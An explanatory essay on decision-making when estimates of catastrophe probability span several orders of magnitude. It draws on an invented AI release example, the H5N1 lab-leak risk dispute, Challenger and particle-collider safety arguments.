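# Deciding under hazard estimates that span several orders of magnitude

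## The decision, the estimates and the terms

Some decisions depend on the probability of an event that has happened rarely or never. Before a regulator licenses a new reactor design, a manufacturer puts a new kind of aircraft into service, or a company releases a new AI system, someone has to judge how likely a catastrophe is without past catastrophes to count. Careful people who study the same case can reach very different estimates. If one analyst puts the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, their estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, and the decision-maker must still choose whether to proceed. Decision theory, risk analysis and the regulation of dangerous industries all offer ways of dealing with such gaps.

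### Hazard, risk and scale

A hazard is something that could cause harm. *Hazard*, an entry in the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's 2017 terminology list, includes hazards from human activities and technology, such as dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills, as well as earthquakes and viruses. Calling something a hazard doesn't specify how likely the harm is or how bad it would be.

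The risk of a hazard combines the probability of the harm with its size. UNDRR's entry *Disaster risk* also ties the term to a specific period of time. A constant 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per year grows to about 3 in 100 over thirty years, so a probability is incomplete without its period.

People also use "risk" in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five technical senses, including the unwanted event itself (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), its cause (smoking is a health risk) and its probability alone. In many technical fields the standard sense is the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The influential Reactor Safety Study of 1975 brought that usage into risk analysis. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected loss of 0.1 deaths, and so does a 1 in 10 chance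 of an accident that kills one. Many people would not regard those two prospects as equally bad, which is a good reason to keep the probability and the size as a pair, even when the next step is to multiply them.

When harm can occur many times a year, the calculation needs a third factor. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly harm from one type of AI-assisted attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the average harm of a success. An error in any of the three changes the estimate by the same proportion.

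An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 are four orders of magnitude apart. The spread is the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the lowest and highest estimates that the decision-maker takes seriously. A linear scale displays such estimates badly. On a one-metre ruler running from zero to 1 in 100, the mark for 1 in 10,000 is one centimetre from the zero end, and the mark for 1 in 1,000,000 is a tenth of a millimetre from it, too close to distinguish from zero. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same length by placing each probability at its exponent, so 10⁻⁶ (1 in 1,000,000) is at −6 and 10⁻² (1 in 100) is at −2.

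### Not knowing and not agreeing

A single analyst's estimate can span several orders of magnitude. After studying a new system, she may conclude only that the chance of catastrophe is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². She can still act on a single figure if she assigns a weight to each value. Equal weights on 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² would give her an overall probability of about 1 in 400, almost all of it from the last value.

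Four people who are each quite sure can produce the same spread. Suppose each names one of those four values and allows for an error of a factor of three either way. The first analyst then excludes everything above 3 in 1,000,000, and the second excludes everything below about 3.3 in 1,000,000. None of the four ranges overlap, so at most one can contain the right answer. The summary "between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻²" fits this group as well as it fits the one unsure person, but nobody in the group is as unsure as it suggests.

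The lone analyst mostly needs more evidence. The four analysts may already have the same evidence but interpret it with different models, in which case more tests might not reduce their disagreement. Combining their estimates into a single figure also requires someone to choose the weights, a judgment none of the four has made.

Economists and decision theorists also distinguish chances that people can measure from chances that they cannot. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for the measurable kind, which he considered "not in effect an uncertainty at all", and reserved "uncertainty" for the rest. He was trying to explain where profit comes from. Competition tends to push prices down to costs even when firms face measurable chances, because they can plan for these as they plan for any other expense. Profit, he argued, must therefore come from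 what nobody can calculate.

Decision theorists kept the distinction, and speak of a decision "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, only the probabilities of textbook dice and coins are known for certain. Almost every real decision is a decision under uncertainty, and treating one as a decision under risk simplifies it. That simplification is sensible for a component with a long and well-documented record of failures, but much less so for a new type of component for which there are only experts' guesses. This account seems better than a sharp division into two kinds, since it lets us judge how far we can rely on a given probability without having to decide whether it exists.

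Deep uncertainty is the most extreme case. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, use the term for decisions in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the model that connects the forces at work, the probabilities to put into that model, and the value to set on the possible outcomes. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* gives a shorter definition that leaves out the values. The shorter definition is more useful for deciding what to do about conflicting estimates, because people who agree on what they want can still differ by four orders of magnitude in their estimates of the hazard.

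### A release decision

We can compare methods using an invented case. A developer has finished an AI system and can release it now or wait a year for safeguards that we assume would remove the danger entirely. Releasing now is worth 1 billion dollars more than waiting, but a catastrophe during that year would cost 1 trillion dollars. Four analysts have examined the system and put the probability of a catastrophe in the year after release at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². Each stands by a single number, so the range reflects disagreement among the analysts rather than one person's uncertainty.

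The trillion-dollar loss in the example is a thousand times the damage threshold in two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both count a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90 percent interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion, so the loss in the example equals the top of that range.

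Take a decision-maker who cares only about expected value, meaning the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Write B for the benefit of releasing now, L for the loss in a catastrophe and p for the probability of one. Waiting serves as the zero point. Then:

Expected value of releasing now = B − pL

The two options come out equal when pL = B. The probability at which that happens is the break-even probability:

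p* = B / L = 1 billion / 1 trillion = 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000

Below p*, releasing has the higher expected value; above it, waiting does. (The formula assumes that the developer collects the billion even if the catastrophe occurs. If a catastrophe would wipe out the benefit as well, the break-even point becomes B / (B + L), or 1 in 1,001, a difference too small to matter.)

| Estimate of p | Expected loss from releasing now | Expected value of releasing now, compared with waiting | Better option |
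|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million dollars | +999 million dollars | Release |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 million dollars | +990 million dollars | Release |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 million dollars | +900 million dollars | Release |
| 10⁻² | 10 billion dollars | −9 billion dollars | Wait |

Weather forecasters have long used the same rule, called the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. A road authority can pay a cost C to treat the roads tonight, or do nothing and lose L if ice forms. It should treat them when the forecast probability of ice is higher than C divided by L. In Palmer and Richardson's example in *Decisions, decisions…!*, precautions cost a tenth of the loss, so the user acts whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1. For the AI developer, C is the billion dollars it gives up by waiting.

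The road authority faces its choice on many nights, so the average cost it minimises is close to the average it will pay, and after a winter it can check whether following the forecasts saved money. Trillion-dollar catastrophes are too rare for losses to average out or for anyone to check the results in this way. Expected value may still be the right guide to a single decision, but the argument for it can't rest on the long run as it does for icy roads.

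The analysts' disagreement affects the developer's choice only if the benefit of early release lies between 1 million and 10 billion dollars, which are the lowest and highest estimates multiplied by the loss of 1 trillion dollars. The benefit here, 1 billion dollars, is within that range. If early release were worth 20 billion dollars, the break-even probability would be 1 in 50, higher than every estimate, and all four analysts could recommend release without changing their estimates. If it were worth only 500,000 dollars, the break-even probability would be 1 in 2,000,000, lower than every estimate, and all four could recommend waiting.

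Where the gaps between the estimates fall matters more than how wide they are. The 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ analysts differ by two orders of magnitude but give the same advice, while the 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² analysts differ by just as much and give opposite advice. Settling the first dispute would not help with this decision, which depends only on whether the probability is above or below 1 in 1,000. The three-to-one majority among the analysts doesn't help either, because expected value gives a majority no authority. Well-known ways of merging the four estimates give results on opposite sides of p*, and rules that don't use a single probability must deal with the same split.

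### What the example leaves out

The example has only one size of catastrophe. Real systems can cause accidents of different sizes, each with its own probability, and the expected loss is the sum of each size's probability multiplied by its loss. Analysts might agree closely about the probability of small accidents, because they have some experience of them, but differ by orders of magnitude about the largest.

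A break-even calculation measures losses only in money, so anyone who wants to include deaths in L must first assign them a dollar value. People who agree on every probability may still refuse to agree on that value. The two state laws avoid this problem by listing deaths and injuries as alternatives to dollar amounts, with no rate of exchange between them.

The calculation assumes that a single decision-maker collects the billion dollars and bears the trillion-dollar loss. This is probably the least realistic of the assumptions, and it makes a large difference to the result. If the developer would bear only 50 billion dollars of the loss, with the rest falling on the public, its private break-even probability rises to 1 in 50, and releasing is in its own interest on all four estimates. A regulator who accepted the same estimates but gave no weight to the developer's billion would prefer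 to wait on all four.

In the example, the safeguards work perfectly and waiting carries no danger of its own. If a year's work removed only half the danger, waiting would save only half the expected loss, and the break-even probability would double to 2 in 1,000. The calculation depends on the difference in risk between the two options. AI developers have a related notion, marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Developers do not all choose the same baseline. The baseline in the example is the safeguarded release a year later, at zero risk. A developer that compared its system with a rival's equally dangerous product could arrive at a much smaller figure for the same release.

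### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of harm of a given size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to do a set amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A ban on any release with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss within a year would turn the example's break-even point into a risk threshold. A regulator could also pick a stricter number. The four analysts would still dispute whether the release complied.

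A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier policy of the AI developer Anthropic that set one at the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ability is only a proxy for risk, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse the system and how well society can defend itself. But Koessler and colleagues judge ability easier to evaluate, and analysts whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by four orders of magnitude may well agree on whether a system passed a test.

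## Why estimates of the same hazard differ by factors of a thousand or more

An unprecedented catastrophe has no earlier cases to count, so analysts usually break the path to it into steps, estimate how likely each step is once the previous ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. For a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, they need the chance that a worker catches the virus and the chance that the infection then spreads out of control. Because the probabilities are multiplied, modest disagreements about the steps can produce enormously different final estimates.

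### How errors multiply

Suppose an estimate is the product of five quantities, and the true value of each could be up to three times higher or three times lower than the best guess. If all five guesses are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, or about 2.4 orders of magnitude. If one analyst uses the low end of every range and another uses the high end, their values for each quantity differ by a factor of nine, but their estimates differ by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000.

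Unrelated errors partly cancel. Treat "a factor of three either way" as a 90 percent range, and assume that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. For n factors, each uncertain by a factor k, with a correlation ρ between the errors in any two of them, the product is uncertain by a factor of

K = k^√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With k = 3 and n = 5, the results are:

| Errors in the five factors | Uncertainty of the product, either way | Lowest to highest |
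|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | Factor of 12 | 2.1 orders of magnitude |
| Partly related (ρ = 0.5) | Factor of 70 | 3.7 orders of magnitude |
| All in the same direction (ρ = 1) | Factor of 243 | 4.8 orders of magnitude |

Independent errors of this size can explain a hundredfold range, but not the ten-thousandfold gap between the analysts in the release example. A gap that wide requires either a much larger error somewhere or errors that are in the same direction, as they often are. An analyst who trusts a laboratory's procedures will choose low values at every step the procedures affect. A single unnoticed fact can also affect several steps at once. For example, if nobody notices that a worker is infected, quarantine and early treatment both fail.

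### The influenza dispute

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu, which kills about 60 percent of people with known infections, so that it could spread between mammals. He and others defended such work as preparation for future pandemics. Critics were publishing risk estimates by 2012, and both sides published more after the US government paused new funding for such experiments in October 2014.

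Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from US accident reports. Workers in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest level of containment, had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infection with a transmissible flu strain would spread worldwide. The result was a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. (They put the deaths at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but their own inputs multiply to about 17 million to 1.6 billion.)

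A month later, Fouchier used the same accident reports in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once every 33 billion years.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected, per laboratory-year | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 (3.3 orders of magnitude) |
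| The infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 (4.3 orders of magnitude) |
| Both | 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million (7.6 orders of magnitude) |

The ratio of 2,000 for infection comes from several smaller adjustments. The average laboratory in the US data had about 34 people with access, while Fouchier's had ten, which accounts for a factor of 3.4. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he replaced the four cases with "less than one". He assumed that sealed cabinets, training and other precautions made his laboratory at least ten times safer. He then divided by about three for vaccination and by five for antiviral drugs.

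More of the gap comes from estimates of what happens after a worker is infected. Fouchier assumed that vaccinated and treated workers would shed a hundredth as much virus, that quarantine would cut their contacts from about 100 people to one at most, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread half as well in humans. Together, these three assumptions reduce the chance of spread by a factor of 20,000 (100 × 100 × 2).

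Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected that the tenfold gain in safety and the hundredfold effect of quarantine were claimed without data. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccine and drugs together reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, and only if someone detects the infection quickly. They also pointed to three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was harmless. Precautions in the original laboratory do not protect people in the receiving laboratory.

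Fouchier's drugs and quarantine measures can reduce the chance of spread only if someone detects the escape. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), cites a simulation, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013), for a 5 to 15 percent chance that an escape would go undetected. Even at 5 percent, or one in 20, drugs and quarantine that worked perfectly in every detected case would reduce the average chance of spread by no more than a factor of 20. Multiplying this by Fouchier's factor of two for ferret adaptation and Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess of 1.7 for the vaccine gives a factor of 68. Dividing Lipsitch and Inglesby's range by 68 gives a chance of spread of about 0.07 to 0.9 percent, which is still hundreds of times higher than Fouchier's estimate.

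Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, asked what the infection rates would mean for the whole field over ten years. If P is the yearly chance that at least one infection reaches the community from one laboratory, the chance that this happens at least once across n laboratories in y years is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿʸ.

| Yearly chance per laboratory | 1 laboratory, 10 years | 30 laboratories, 10 years |
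|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 (US accident reports) | 2% | 45% |
| 2 in 10,000 (Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory) | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Even with Fouchier's infection rate, Klotz calculated an expected 14 deaths per laboratory per year, by assuming a 10 percent chance that an infection would cause a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, replied that his own figure for the chance of onward spread was about 1 in 100,000. Using that figure in place of the 10 percent reduces Klotz's result to 0.0014 deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier also disputed Klotz's count of 30 laboratories, saying that just over a handful did such work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) gives a count of 14 in 2017,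 so Klotz's count was probably too high by a factor of about two, a small difference compared with the ten-thousandfold disagreement about spread. Fouchier accepted that his tenfold safety factor needed more analysis and that vaccines were not readily available for some of the strains.

### Which past cases to count

Much of the argument about infection rates concerned the reference class, the group of past cases an analyst treats as similar enough to the new one to supply a frequency. Fouchier wanted to count only accidents with viruses, and preferably only in laboratories like his. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that he had removed bacterial infections from the count but left bacterial laboratories in the denominator, and that they knew of no evidence that virologists have fewer accidents.

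Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, defended using a broad class of laboratory incidents. He attributed 79 percent of 749 incidents in one set of US records, and 67 percent of 128 in another, to human error, and argued that people make such errors at much the same rate whatever pathogen they handle. If he is right, accidents with less dangerous organisms are good evidence about engineered flu. But the smaller set of records gave a probability of release five to ten times higher than the larger set. The smaller set included tuberculosis infections that laboratories would not necessarily have reported to the other system.

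An analyst can estimate a hazard from a narrow class of past cases that closely resembles the new case but may contain no accidents, or from a broad class that contains accidents but may not resemble it. Collecting more data on either class would not settle which one to use.

The physicist Richard Feynman found the same problem when he investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In his appendix to the official report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought careful work might bring that below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no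 crew, so the figures did not apply to the Shuttle. By its retirement in 2011, the Shuttle had flown 135 times and NASA had lost two, about 1 in 68 flights, which was much closer to the record of earlier rockets than to the managers' estimate. This is only one example, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence from anyone who says the general record does not apply to their case.

### Which event to count

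Two analysts who agree about a hazard can also publish different numbers because they are estimating different events. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk. Their median probability that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 was 5 percent, but their median probability that one would cause human extinction in the same period was 0.05 percent, a hundred times lower.

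The influenza dispute contains less obvious differences of this sort. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance of global spread. Fouchier applied his reductions to that range but called the result the chance of "onward transmission", which could mean a single further case. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a rate of 2 in 1,000 for any infection of a worker, but Klotz used it for infections that had already escaped into the community. Units cause confusion too. Fouchier's yearly probability of an infection that spreads is at most 3 in a trillion per worker, and ten times that for his ten-person laboratory. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* gives the per-worker figure as the laboratory's.

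The scope of an estimate can matter just as much. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance of a pandemic caused by accidents in US research. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies by four to include the rest of the world, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent. The estimate rises eightfold because it covers more events, while the estimated risk from US accidents stays the same.

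Differences in event, period, unit and scope are easy to remove. If the analysts state all four, they can convert most of their figures to a common basis, and any gap that remains between those figures is a disagreement about the hazard.

### Measuring relative risk instead

During the funding pause, the US National Institutes of Health paid the research firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent analysis, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon modelled equipment failures and human errors, then the early spread of an infection, then a global outbreak. But its main purpose was to compare risks, and Casagrande (2016), who led the work, described the aim in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* as finding how much the risk changes when researchers modify a virus instead of studying its natural form.

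Comparing two risks avoids some of the error that builds up when uncertain estimates are multiplied. If nobody knows how often tired workers make mistakes, but the rate is the same for two viruses, it cancels when one risk is divided by the other. The team therefore estimated that a worker was about a tenth as likely to catch a pandemic flu strain at biosafety level 3 as seasonal flu at level 2, with a range of only 0.07 to 0.15. It also concluded that a strain as transmissible as pandemic flu that killed at least 5 percent of those infected would be a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain then known.

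A ratio can show which experiments deserve the most caution, but deciding whether even the safest is worth doing requires an absolute probability. The team reluctantly supplied one. Undark reports it as one accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years across US influenza and coronavirus laboratories, with about a 1 in 250 chance that an infection leads to a pandemic. That 0.4 percent chance lies between the rival figures for spread, much nearer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's on a logarithmic scale. Because it covers several kinds of virus, it doesn't settle the argument about Fouchier's virus.

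Others then drew very different numbers from the same report. Multiplying the two figures in Undark gives a yearly chance of about 0.05 to 0.13 percent for the whole country. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2016) used largely Gryphon's numbers to reach a chance of 1.8 in 100,000 for ten laboratories working on altered bird flu for ten years, or 0.00018 percent a year. The estimates differ partly because they cover different laboratories and viruses.

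### Disagreement about AI

Estimates of catastrophe from AI have even less of a record behind them. The best-known early comparison is a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and is described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023). In it, 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions, estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 percent and about 2 percent.

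Each group's estimate was four to six times higher for catastrophe than for extinction. For the same event, the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of six to eight. Comparing the higher group's estimate for catastrophe with the lower group's estimate for extinction would combine the two effects and produce a gap of about a factor of thirty.

Definitions vary even more between studies. A 2026 Delphi study, a survey in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's, asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk up to 2030. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in damage. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is some 800 times as many deaths. The tournament also covered the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 15 to 20 times as long as the Delphi study's four or five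 years. At a constant yearly risk, a 3 percent chance over the longer period corresponds to about 0.2 percent over the shorter one, although few people on either side expect the risk from AI to stay constant.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from the two extremes of opinion on AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, a ratio of more than 160. Neither group moved much after long discussion. But when the researchers asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median was 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The groups mostly disagreed about how soon and in what form serious harm might come, which still matters a great deal for decisions made this century.

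*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, whose answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. This looks like another dispute about reference classes, since people have long experience of controlling tools and none of controlling agents more capable than themselves. The experts also differed in how many concepts from AI safety research they knew, and the least concerned knew the fewest. Only 21 percent of the sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The link between knowledge and concern doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them.

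### Whether to use numbers at all

Rozell reports that when Lipsitch presented his calculations at a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Fouchier published his own estimate the following month. His complaint still deserves an answer, and people with no laboratory to defend have made similar ones. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist and risk analysis specialist who advised on the US review, told Undark that Gryphon's 1,021-page report looked authoritative but was "essentially unauditable". Casagrande himself agreed that the report's complexity let readers take from it whatever supported their case. Rozell argues that where data are scarce and values differ, putting a number on a subjective judgment only creates suspicion, and that researchers would do better to look for safer experiments.

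The usual argument for stating a probability is that a decision implies one whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a year of experiments in one laboratory would save 100 lives, and a pandemic would kill 17 million people. An official who compares expected deaths and approves the work is treating the chance that it causes a pandemic as lower than 100 divided by 17 million, or about 6 in a million. If she refuses, she is treating the chance as higher. Her decision still implies this figure if she leaves it out of her report, but the omission makes the figure harder for others to challenge.

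The reply proves less than people sometimes claim, because it gives only an upper or lower limit on the probability, and only for someone who is weighing expected losses. An official who follows a different rule, such as forbidding any experiment that could start a pandemic, hasn't committed herself to a probability. Needing a number also doesn't make the available one accurate, and a flawed argument can produce a figure far smaller than its evidence supports.

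Because Fouchier published his numbers, his critics could find the two factors of 100 that produce most of the difference over onward spread. Without those numbers, they could have disputed only his general confidence in his laboratory. Rozell's suspicion seems more justified for a final figure quoted alone, like "once in 33 billion years", than for the list of assumptions behind it.

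## How small a probability the evidence can support

Fouchier's figure of less than one onward infection in 33 billion years is right only if his assumptions about sealed cabinets, drugs and quarantine are right. The chance that at least one of them is badly wrong must be far higher than 1 in 33 billion. The reliability of the reasoning behind such a figure can therefore matter more than the figure itself.

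### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the analyst's argument is sound. The analyst supplies P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The decision-maker needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe all things considered:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

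In their example, an analyst reports a probability of 10⁻⁹. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is a thousand times the reported probability, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the analyst had reported 10⁻¹² instead, the result would still be about 10⁻⁶. The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities, such as an estimate of 10 percent, because it adds only about one in a million.

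In the influenza dispute, suppose an official is 99 percent sure that Fouchier's argument is sound and, if it is unsound, would accept Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year. The formula then gives her an overall probability of about 1 in a million, roughly 30,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

In the release example, a decision-maker might give the argument for 10⁻⁶ a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed and use the highest estimate, 10⁻², if it were. Her overall estimate would then be just over 1 in 1,000, which is the break-even probability.

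P(not A) at least has some evidence behind it. Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its background theory (T), the adequacy of the model built from that theory (M) and the correctness of the calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

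As evidence of error rates, they cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time when they give drugs, and about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. They therefore think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation.

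Many such errors don't change the conclusion, and nobody has measured the rate of errors large enough to hide a catastrophe. That rate could be well below 1 in 1,000. But suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if the argument fails. A reader could then take a reported probability of 10⁻⁹ at face value only if the chance of a flaw were below one in a million. None of the cited error rates is close to that low.

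P(X | not A) is harder to estimate. It is the probability the reader would assign to X after discarding the argument, and Ord and colleagues admit that people often have very little idea what it should be. A rival analysis supplied a value in the influenza dispute, but there is usually no comparable analysis for a machine that might destroy the planet.

### Particle colliders and the atmosphere

Physicists had to make a safety argument of this kind for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened near New York around 1999. Some people feared that it would create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. In an influential analysis, physicists argued that cosmic rays produce similar collisions throughout space, and that strangelets made there would have destroyed stars at a rate astronomers would have noticed. They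 estimated that the probability of producing a dangerous strangelet was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. Even if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

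When a reported probability is tiny, doubt about the argument behind it raises the probability on average, though that correction might seem to suggest that doubt could just as well lower it. Ord and colleagues answer this objection to the approach by pointing out that almost any other value is higher. Finding a flaw can lower an estimate of one in a billion by at most one in a billion, but it can raise the estimate by far more. The average therefore goes up even if most flaws turn out to be harmless, as this one did.

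The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008, raised fears that it could create black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the safety argument changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but no experiment has confirmed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

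In the resulting 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argue that black holes would evaporate under several different physical theories. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If the black holes were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the Earth or have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

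This layering also reduces the effect of doubt about any one argument, even if that doubt can never be removed entirely. Suppose two arguments each support a probability of 10⁻⁹, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated. Both fail only one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when every argument fails, the overall probability is about 10⁻⁶ with one argument and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with both. But if the arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the overall probability is about 10⁻⁷, so adding the second argument lowers it only tenfold.

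Independence is easy to overestimate. A magnet unit for the LHC exploded in a 2007 test because its designers had missed a simple balance of forces, which four engineering reviews also failed to catch. Johnson also points out that all five members of CERN's safety assessment group came from its own theory division. He concludes that a computed probability is virtually meaningless when the chance of error is much larger. That goes a little too far, since a low P(X | A) is still necessary, though not sufficient, for a low P(X).

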